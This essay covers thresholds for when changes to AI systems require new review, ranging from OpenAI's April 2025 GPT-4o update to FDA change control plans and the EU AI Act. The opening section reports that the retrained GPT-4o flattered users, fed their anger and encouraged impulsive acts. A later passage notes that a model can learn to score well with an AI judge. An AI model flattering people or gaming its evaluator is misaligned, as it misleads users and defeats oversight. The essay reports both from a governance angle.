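# Material Change Thresholds for AI Systems: Setting Them in Advance and Keeping Them Under Commercial Pressure

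## What a material change threshold is and why it is set in advance

A material change threshold is a stated line between changes to an AI system that require a new review, new safeguards or public disclosure and changes that do not. It is needed because a system's makers keep changing it after it has been assessed. They retrain it, connect it to new tools and rewrite its instructions. Sometimes only knowledge of the system changes, as when a tester discovers that a model can do something dangerous that nobody had checked for. Either kind of change is material if it is large enough to require one of those responses. Regulators of medical devices, banks and aircraft all use similar thresholds, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now write their own.

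In April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on a Friday. Late on Sunday OpenAI patched the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the old version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had not announced the change because it expected "a fairly subtle update". It published system cards, which describe its safety testing, only for "big new launches".

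OpenAI tested the update, and it did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests that could hold up a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users liked it, a decision the company later called wrong. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model kept the same name, and OpenAI's account mentions no written line between a subtle update and a big launch that could have settled whether this was still the system the company had assessed before.

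### Baseline, trigger and response

The *baseline* is the assessed version of a system, against which people compare later ones. It is hard to define because repeating a training procedure produces a different model each time, owing to random factors such as the order of the training examples. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained one language model 59 times to detect made-up answers, changing only the random seed. Most runs scored about 0.97 out of 1. About one in five missed the required score, so a check of a single run would pass the procedure about four times in five. Several of the runs that missed it did little better than guessing.

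Choi and colleagues also checked the documentation of 300 retrained models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found none that reported how often a run fails. They want developers to make a claim of the form $\Pr[S(h) < \tau] \le \varepsilon$, where $h$ is the model that a fresh run produces, $S(h)$ is its score, $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable score and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable failure rate. The developer would also record who chose $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$, since both are judgments about how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. A baseline may therefore be one finished model or the procedure that produces such models, and a review of the model does not cover the procedure.

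A more basic problem is that outsiders cannot tell which version they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Much also changes without retraining when a company alters a filter or a system prompt, as OpenAI did in its Sunday-night patch. The study covers only what is visible from outside, and one person did the scoring, with a co-author auditing the evidence. Still, it found one hosting company, Replicate, that labels each deployed model with a fingerprint computed from its contents, so the technology for setting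 a fixed baseline exists.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) relates the European Union's AI Act to the old philosophical puzzle of when a changed thing is still the same thing. On this reading, the Act counts a system as a new one once it has been modified past a certain degree.

Once there is a baseline, a regime needs a *threshold*, a *trigger* (the event or measurement that shows somebody has crossed the threshold) and a required response. It is easy to have one without the others. A company can promise stronger safeguards for any dangerous model but never run the test that would identify one. It can also run the test and file the score without being required to act on it.

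Abraham and Bucknall say that terms such as "material change" rarely come with a clear behavioural threshold, and they propose a separate response for each kind of trigger. An update that shifts a model's scores on a set of capability tests by more than a fixed amount, or adds a dangerous ability, would lead to a full re-evaluation. If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift too far from its earlier answers, the provider would update its documentation. If the provider changes a component such as a filter, it would log and disclose the change within a set period. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they warn that companies may tune their models to the reference tests while behaviour drifts elsewhere. A drift trigger might well have caught the April update, because it responds to changes that nobody thought to test for, but it would only have required the provider to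 update its documentation.

### Rules and standards

A threshold can be a number or a judgment. Lawyers call the number a rule ("no faster than 55 miles an hour") and the judgment a standard ("no faster than is reasonable"). The legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), traced the difference to when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anybody drives, while courts decide what a standard requires case by case afterwards, leaving drivers to guess in the meantime. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply, which favours them for situations that come up often.

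Under European guidance on AI, a modification that uses a third of the computing power of the original training may create a new model. Anybody with the training records can check whether a modification meets this threshold. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) leaves open whether the threshold captures the changes that matter. The April update to GPT-4o presumably used far less than a third, but it changed how the model treated people. Developers can also avoid a numerical threshold by splitting one large change into several small ones that each stay under it.

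*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a standard instead, for AI that government agencies use. An agency would have to give notice of a "material model change", meaning an update that significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the population concerned. The paper argues that requiring full procedure for every minor adjustment would halt deployment. That seems right, but someone has to decide what "significantly" means, and unless the law provides otherwise, it will probably be the agency that wants the update.

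By Kaplow's reasoning, AI updates seem suited to rules because they are frequent. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But updates differ from one another in ways that are hard to list beforehand, so some judgment is probably unavoidable, and the timing of that judgment matters a great deal.

### Why the timing matters

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always picks the best policy for the present moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. Suppose a government would rather nobody lived on a flood plain. Once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth their cost. People foresee this, so they build houses, and army engineers then build the dams. Formally, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be what people do in two successive periods, given by the functions $X_1$ and $X_2$, let $\pi_2$ be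 the policy in the second period, and let $S$ be social welfare. A government that waits until the second period to choose $\pi_2$ takes $x_1$ as given. The best plan also includes the welfare effect of people adjusting $x_1$ to the policy they expect, which is $\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$. The two choices agree only if this term is zero. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, and it does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". A launch schedule can work the same way. If staff expect managers to waive a safety review for any finished product, they leave no time for one in the schedule, and by the time managers have to decide, the review really is very expensive.

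The obvious remedy is *precommitment*, which means binding a later decision now because one expects to be tempted when the time comes. The political theorist Jon Elster's example was Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) requires a binding act to set off some process in the outside world, so merely resolving to be firm does not count. Elster later became more doubtful about precommitment in politics. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) repeats a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster judges the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view, and points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. Similarly, a company's safety policy may be an attempt by one group of employees to bind another, or by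 this year's board to bind next year's, and the people it binds may never have agreed with it. Elster's earlier requirement also applies to companies. If a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, the policy is only a resolution, because nothing outside the company holds it in place.

The third consideration is motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can build a justification that looks reasonable. They do this by searching memory and weighing evidence selectively, and they can be sincere throughout. Such a justification is easier to build around a vague threshold than around a number fixed in advance. Kunda also found that people who want above all to be accurate tend to use the methods they consider most appropriate, which is a reason to give the judgment to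 somebody who gains nothing from either answer.

### The same review at two prices

Suppose a company is deciding, a year ahead, whether to require a safety review of every large update. The review would remove a 10% chance of a $50 million harm, for an average saving of $5 million. It costs $2 million when planned that early. The company expects a net gain of $3 million, so it writes the rule.

A year later the update is ready. The company has bought the advertising, and a rival is about to release something similar. The review would still save 5 million, but stopping for it would now cost 20 million. That is a net loss of 15 million, so a manager who does the sum correctly will want to skip it. The risk is unchanged, but the company now has a *later business case*, meaning commercial reasons for avoiding a trigger that arise only after somebody has set the threshold. At a cost of 2 million,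 the review is worth doing if the chance of harm is above 4%, but at 20 million the chance has to be above 40%. For any risk in between, the decision depends on when it is made. In practice the manager may never describe this as trading safety for money, since it is easier to conclude that the update is small and the rule does not apply.

This assumes that the company bears all of the harm. If half of it falls on outsiders, the review is worth only 2.5 million to the company, which will skip it once it costs more than that, rather than more than 5 million. If the company bears a fifth, the review is worth 1 million to it, less than even the early price of 2 million, although society as a whole would still gain 3 million from the review. The break-even share is 40%. Below that, foresight inside the company does not help, and either the rule has to come from outside or the law has to make the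 company pay for more of the harm.

### When the rule deserves to change

The manager has a stronger case than this suggests. The 20 million may be a real cost, customers go without something useful, and a small firm might not survive the delay. The manager also knows more than whoever wrote the rule did. The 10% was a guess, and if a year of testing has lowered the estimate to 1%, the review saves half a million and is not worth doing at either price. The rule may also measure the wrong thing. In the GPT-4o episode, the tests OpenAI had prepared found no problem, while a few experts with an unquantified feeling were right, which is awkward for anyone who favours fixed criteria. Speed matters too, because the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for changes to economic rules is a long time for a product that goes through five major updates in a year.

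Part of the answer is that the 20 million depends on the rule. If staff believe that the review will happen, they plan for it and it costs 2 million. The full price then falls due only when a trigger takes everybody by surprise. Each planned review gains 3 million and each surprise loses 15, so if a fraction $q$ of reviews are surprises, the rule pays when $3(1-q) - 15q > 0$, which is to say when fewer than one in six are. These are toy figures, and it isn't obvious that AI development would stay under such a limit, given how hard it is to predict what a new model will be able to do. (On the other hand, a surprising test result is just the sort of news that ought to push the 10% up.)

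Some revisions are legitimate, and Kydland and Prescott themselves made an exception for emergencies. One sign that a revision reflects learning rather than rationalising is that it rests on new evidence. A finding about the risk that nobody had when they wrote the rule counts as new, but the expense of delays does not, because everybody already knew about it. Another sign is that the person revising the rule has no stake in the result.

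The direction of past revisions is also informative. If the original rule was as likely to be too strict as too lax, five loosenings in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. A developer that deliberately started out cautious could loosen five times in good faith, but it should have announced that plan at the start. It also matters whether the rule changed before or after the result was in sight. Raising a limit in the week a model exceeds it is more suspect than raising it when no model is near. None of the four signs is proof, since new evidence can arrive just before a launch. After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would treat problems of model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It had a stake, but the revision looks like learning because the evidence was new, the change made OpenAI's own launches harder, and it came before the next update was up for decision.

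### Five questions for any regime

Regimes for handling material changes use quite different terms, but the same five questions apply to all of them. The answers for GPT-4o in April 2025 show how much a regime can leave undecided.

1. What is the baseline? For GPT-4o it was presumably the previous version, though users had no means of checking which version they had.
2. What is the trigger? A system card followed from a "big new launch", and OpenAI's account gives no test for bigness.
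3. Who judges it? OpenAI did, with a finished update in hand.
4. What does crossing it cost? At the least, the work of publishing a system card. Holding the update back would also have meant withholding a version that trial users liked.
5. Who may change the rule? OpenAI alone, and a week after the rollout it did so, in a post on its own website.

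## Medical devices: change plans authorised by the FDA before the change

Companies that sell medical software in the United States have less freedom than OpenAI to set their own rules, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of their products before sale and some later changes. Since December 2022, federal law has expressly allowed the agency to authorise changes in advance. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), which lists the updates it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker doesn't have to file anything new before releasing an update that passes its tests.

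### The ordinary rule

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one. Riskier devices need *premarket approval*, which requires more evidence. A third route, De Novo, is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no older equivalent.

Once a device has 510(k) clearance, a federal regulation (21 CFR 807.81(a)(3)) requires a new submission for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a submission, with some exceptions. The maker is the first to decide whether a change meets the threshold. If it decides that no new submission is needed, it must still document the change in its own quality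 records, as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains. In Kaplow's terms, the 510(k) threshold is a standard, and the company applying it has usually finished the update and wants to ship it.

Requiring a new submission for each significant change works badly for software that its makers retrain often. Retraining can change a model's answers for every patient even when the device looks the same and has the same purpose, so it is hard to rule out a significant effect. The median wait for clearance was 142 days among the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, according to *2025 Year in Review* by the consultancy Innolitics. A company that retrained every three months would have its next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one. It could retrain less often, or decide that its changes were not significant and so did not need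 a submission.

Makers of medical AI generally lock their models once they have authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale. Locking keeps the baseline clear, but the device may become outdated as patients and scanners change. Journal articles, by contrast, often describe medical AI as software that evolves as new data come in, and *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues on this basis that validating a device once is not enough. The history of updates is also hard to reconstruct. To measure how often makers update their devices, *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) first had to work out which FDA records belonged to the same product, because company and product names vary from one approval to the next.

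### How the plans became law

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA introduced the idea of authorising change plans in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 then added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section exempts a change that would otherwise need a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may attach performance requirements to the plan and may require the maker to notify people if the device stops working as intended. The section covers all devices, with or without AI.

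The FDA then published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint guiding principles the same year, which require planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. (The EU AI Act also has an exemption for changes that a provider determined in advance.) The FDA issued the final guidance on 4 December 2024. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* found it largely consistent with the draft. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, thought the most noteworthy change was to the title, which now referred to AI in general rather than only to machine learning.

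The current version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It covers what a plan must include, how the FDA will review it, what labelling it needs and when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other countries may follow. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national agencies, finalised a document on how regulators could adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

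### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a *description of modifications*, which lists each planned change and the reason for it. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These might include retraining on more data of the same kind to improve accuracy, accepting images from a new scanner model, or tuning the device for a group of patients within the population it already serves. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

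The *modification protocol* is the longest part and covers the method for each change, starting with data. The maker has to explain where new data will come from and how it will keep the test data away from the people building the model. It also has to specify the *reference standard*, the method for establishing the right answer in each test case, such as having a panel of clinicians read the same scan. The maker then describes its retraining practices, identifying which parts of the model may change and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift in the data over time.

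The protocol then sets the performance tests, with metrics, statistical methods and acceptance criteria chosen beforehand. The maker compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Comparing it with the original guards against splitting, because a series of small losses will show up there even if each is too small to notice against the version before. The last part of the protocol, the update procedure, covers how the maker will install the change, what it will tell users, how it will revise the label and how it will monitor for problems afterwards.

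In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, explains how the tests control the risks, and then considers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why the combination needs its own assessment.

The update to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, is one of the few with a published account. Fibresolve's change plan was part of its original De Novo authorisation. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original device for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The makers also checked that the new version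 did no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

### Leaving the plan or changing it

A plan cannot include changes to the device's intended use, or changes that would stop a 510(k) device from being substantially equivalent to the older device it relied on. The FDA also expects most plans to keep the *indications for use* (the conditions and patients the device is for) unchanged, because it would struggle to judge such changes in advance. It allows a few exceptions, such as naming an additional compatible device. It is willing to consider updates that software carries out automatically, and suggests that makers limit their range. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that this is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or for swapping in any new model.

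To amend a plan, the maker generally has to send the FDA a new submission, preferably with the edits tracked. The agency then focuses its review on the changes. Baumhardt regrets that a shorter submission, the Special 510(k), can be used to amend a plan but not to establish one. Either way, a maker whose update narrowly misses a limit cannot relax that limit on its own.

The penalty for departing from a plan is serious on paper. A maker departs from its plan if it releases a significant change that the plan does not list, or a listed change without following the protocol. The device is then generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, which makes it unlawful to ship between states, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. This is a binding act in Elster's early sense. The guidance is not binding, but the statute is, and its exemption covers only changes that are consistent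 with the authorised plan. A maker can still leave a plan unused or file an ordinary submission instead.

It is uncertain whether the FDA would use these powers. Baumhardt describes the penalties but names no maker that has incurred them, and the published studies of authorised plans report no enforcement cases. The FDA's warning letters to individual firms could still include one. Plans are also new, so makers have had little time to break them.

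### Retraining an intensive-care alarm

The first of the guidance's six hypothetical devices is software that monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels of patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to cut false alarms without missing more emergencies. Its plan requires a statistically significant fall in the false-alarm rate and a sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures below are illustrative.

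Suppose that the original device catches 90% of emergencies and that the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker runs both versions on the same $n$ recorded emergencies. Let $b$ be the number that only the original catches and $c$ the number that only the retrained version catches. The estimated change in sensitivity is $\hat d = (c-b)/n$, with standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

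The update passes if $\hat d - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} > -0.02$, which means the data make a loss of 2 points or more implausible. This is stricter than requiring only that the measured loss be below 2 points.

Suppose the original version catches 1,800 of 2,000 recorded emergencies and the retrained version catches 1,790, with $b = 60$ and $c = 50$. The estimated loss is 0.5 percentage points and the standard error is about 0.52 points, so the lower bound is a loss of about 1.5 points, which is inside the margin. False alarms also fall from 20% to 15% of 4,000 recordings of stable patients, far more than chance would explain. The maker updates the label, tells its users, files the results in its own records and releases the new version without making a submission to the FDA.

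The result depends heavily on the size of the test. With 200 emergencies and the same proportions, the estimated loss is still half a point, but the lower bound is a loss of about 3.8 points, so the update fails. The sample size belongs in the plan because a maker that could choose it after seeing some results would have a good deal of control over the outcome.

The baseline also matters. If each update were compared only with the version before it, a half-point loss would pass every time, and sensitivity would fall to 86% after eight updates. The same series would fail by the third update if each version were compared with the original device.

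The FDA's second scenario for this device falls outside the plan. After retraining, sensitivity and false alarms are unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. Patients might well benefit, but the maker needs a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. The FDA treats a ventilator program the same way in another example. Its maker carries out a change listed in its plan but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it also needs a new submission. In both cases the product may be better, but the maker lacks a test that the FDA agreed to before the results came in.

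### What agreeing early achieves

When the FDA reviews a plan, neither the maker nor the agency knows how the future update will score. The maker writes the first draft and presumably prefers easy limits, but it cannot yet tell which limit will matter, and the agency can reject the plan. A reviewer with doubts can do so without having to keep a useful product off the market. If the two sides cannot agree on how to fix the plan's defects, the FDA may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

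A plan also gives a maker less reason to understate a change. Ordinarily, a maker that admits a change is significant has to wait several months, but under a plan there is no wait if the change passes its tests. Advance planning had the same effect on the safety review in the earlier toy example. The temptation remains for updates that narrowly fail their tests, because they still face the full delay.

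The maker is still the first to judge whether an update is consistent with the plan, though this is a narrower question than whether a change "could significantly affect" safety. It also decides how to interpret a failed test. The maker must promise not to release a change after an "unresolvable failure", but if an analysis finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, the failure does not count as unresolvable and the maker may test again. The rule has legitimate uses, such as when a data file is corrupted. But the people looking for a cause already know the result and would like a different one, and Kunda would expect people in that situation to find a respectable justification.

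Repeated attempts are a related weakness. A retrained alarm that has lost 2 points of sensitivity should pass the test above by luck about 2.5% of the time. If the maker tests 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40%. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent bias, but it does not cap the number of attempts. A plan could easily include a cap, or a criterion that tightens with each attempt.

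Another worry is that makers will write plans broad enough to cover almost anything. The main safeguard is that each listed change needs its own test, and the FDA recommends a table that links the two. The agency must also find the device safe and effective, or substantially equivalent, taking every listed change into account. It decides case by case how broad a plan can be, and accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader one. The firmness of the threshold therefore depends on the reviewer who agreed to it, but the reviewer, unlike the maker, has no product to sell.

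### How many devices have plans

Most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of AI devices with plans over several years. It found 43 plans among 794 devices, the first from the third quarter of 2023, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which covered only 2024, found a higher share, as did Innolitics for 2025.

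| Count | Devices authorised in | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 43 of 794 | 5.4% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 2024 | 28 of 168 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 30 of 295 | 10% |

These counts are inconsistent, since the two single-year counts add up to 58 plans but the three-year count is 43. Different definitions of an AI device may explain some of the gap, but the public records are also unreliable. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans. For nine of them, the FDA's public database disagreed with the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. The review also counted 170 devices with plans across all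 medical fields, but that total probably includes devices without AI.

Use seems to be growing, at least in radiology, where 22 of the 34 devices were cleared in 2025, after the final guidance. Still, few makers want a plan, which is puzzling because it would save them months of waiting. Dabek and colleagues think there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. A maker has to describe its future updates before the first version has been used on many patients, which is probably hard. Arguing with the FDA over a plan might also delay the original clearance, and a maker can avoid that delay by dropping the plan. Some makers may also be content with the ordinary rule because it lets them decide for themselves that a change is not significant.

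The same radiology review notes that the FDA denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on scans, from the 510(k) process altogether. An exemption would have removed most of the reason for having a change plan. The review interprets the denial as a sign that the FDA prefers to handle changes after sale through these plans.

The public can see only part of what the FDA has agreed to. Dabek and colleagues looked for four publicly reported elements of each plan: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. They found the list for 90% of plans, the protocol for 83% and all four elements for 72%. The radiology review scored public summaries against a stricter set of eight points taken from the FDA's guidance, and the scores ranged from 0 to 8 with a mean of 5. The listed changes were mostly retraining,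 wider compatibility and "algorithm optimization", a term that could cover nearly any change. None of the summaries included continuous performance monitoring or a predefined level of drift that would prompt retraining.

A plan may be more detailed than its public summary, because makers are allowed to leave out trade secrets. The FDA has read the full plan, but a hospital that wants to know how much sensitivity its alarm may lose has only the summary. There seems to be little reason to keep the acceptance criteria secret, and the FDA itself recommends publishing the performance requirements that an update has to meet. Making publication a condition of authorisation, as the radiology review proposes, would let outsiders check whether a threshold had been kept.

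### Recalls and slow decline

Two studies of AI device recalls cannot show whether change plans make updates safer, because they categorise recalls by how the device failed and do not separate faults introduced by an update from faults present at clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* followed 950 AI devices and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a separate study from 2025, found 40 devices with 113 recalls and traced 85 of the recalls to software problems such as lost scans and wrong doses.

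AI device recalls seem to cluster around a few causes. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), the five most common root causes made up 86% of AI device recalls, compared with 73% for software-related devices and just over 60% for all 510(k) devices. However, two of the top five were "other" and "under investigation by firm", and without them the AI figure drops to 64%.

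The timing of recalls suggests that many faults were present from the start. In the study of 950 devices, 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general, although some of those devices may have had an update in that year. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 cohort study, supports this interpretation. It found that missing information on clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. Poor testing of the original device is a particular problem for change plans because a plan typically requires that an update be no worse than the original. If nobody tested the original properly, an update can meet that requirement and still be poor.

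A device can also get worse while its maker does nothing. Suppose the intensive-care alarm stays locked while the hospital's patients change, and it loses 0.2 points of sensitivity a month. After a year it has lost 2.4 points, more than the margin that would have blocked an update, but the ordinary rule requires no review because nobody has modified the device. According to *AEGIS*, the problem will not appear in the FDA's adverse event database either, because gradual decline is not a reportable event.

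A maker with an authorised plan can retrain as soon as it notices the decline. The maker may also include in the plan a level of drift that prompts retraining, and section 515C lets the FDA require notice when a device stops working as intended. But a plan permits repairs and does not by itself require them, so the maker may leave it unused. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) objects that current guidance also does not specify how to measure safety over time. It proposes continuous limits on a device's calibration (how well its stated probabilities match what happens), on its worst losses, and on its *cumulative regret*, the running total of how much worse its decisions turned out than the best available alternative. A running total would reveal the alarm's decline long before any single month looked unusual, though the regulator would still have to choose the limit.

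Newer devices built on generative AI are harder to evaluate because their free-form answers are difficult to score automatically. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026. Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another's answers, and may use its scores to choose between candidate updates. The article *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The discussion paper would extend the independence requirement to them, but it leaves open what evidence an update needs if a judge selected it. The article proposes that makers document a separate clinical evaluation of any such update under the plan's protocol. It describes its specific requirements as untested, and 19 of its 66 references are preprints. Still, some separate check seems necessary,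 because a model that has learned to produce answers the judge scores highly will also do well on any acceptance test scored by that judge.

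## The EU AI Act: when a modified system counts as new

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also lets a company plan changes in advance and make them later without a new review. It covers far more than medicine, and for many systems no outside body like the FDA has to approve the plan.

The Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets these requirements. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*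 (2026), which amended the Act, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that involve outside assessors, so the maker of a hiring tool assesses its own product.

### The definition and its exemption

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4) and recital 128, the modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment.

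The baseline is therefore the initial assessment, and a large change can fall below the threshold if the provider planned for it. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and recorded them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's change plans, except that the provider of a hiring tool both writes and approves the plan.

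*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), traces the concept of substantial modification to older European product law. Under the European Commission's "Blue Guide" to that law, the question is whether a change takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. A company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect, so a new assessment may cost much less than the first.

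The word "affects" in the definition is hard to apply. Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, and almost any retraining changes accuracy a little, so a literal reading would cover nearly every unplanned update. CERRE suggests asking whether a change *significantly* affects performance, bias or robustness. That test is more workable, but it reintroduces the kind of judgment that the FDA's ordinary rule leaves to makers.

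Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose, becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system but must help the new provider, for example by handing over technical documentation and describing known failure modes. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE found nothing that directly requires the new provider to tell the original provider about the change.

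### A hiring tool

In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that the vendor assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeding it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE thinks this is probably a substantial modification, since the purpose, data and functions have all changed. The retailer would then become a provider, even though it thought of itself as a customer.

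CERRE then varies the example, changing less each time. The retailer might add no data or features but use the tool for every job it advertises, from warehouse staff to finance director. The purpose is still hiring, and CERRE finds it unclear when wider use within one listed purpose becomes a substantial modification. The vendor's wording probably matters most. The purpose has changed if the assessment covered "entry-level retail roles", but if it covered "job applicants", the retailer is using the tool as intended, although nobody may have tested how well it ranks finance directors.

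Next, suppose the HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data hasn't changed, but the model may start to favour some demographic groups slightly more. Retraining falls under the exemption if the vendor planned for it and set limits on the results. If the vendor never considered that customers might retrain the model, a shift between groups could affect compliance, and the retailer might become a provider through what looks like maintenance. Small shifts can also add up, as they did for the intensive-care alarm. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would raise compliance costs.

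In another variant, the HR department changes only the settings, using the vendor's interface to change the weight of each criterion and lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. The vendor would struggle to claim it didn't foresee customers using a control it gave them, but it may have assessed the tool only at the default settings. A careful vendor would test the extremes and block any settings outside the tested range. The case is harder when the vendor offers the full range of settings but has tested only the defaults.

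Finally, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. The retailer has done nothing, and the vendor is still the provider. The answer again depends on what the initial assessment covered. The vendor has a good claim to the exemption if its plan names the tests a replacement model must pass. A statement that the vendor may update the model from time to time should not be enough, because the vendor would have foreseen the change without assessing it. The vendor would also need a way to detect updates that the model's supplier does not announce.

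### A chain of systems in a hospital

The hospital in CERRE's second example uses four systems from different vendors, each assessed separately. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises an alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

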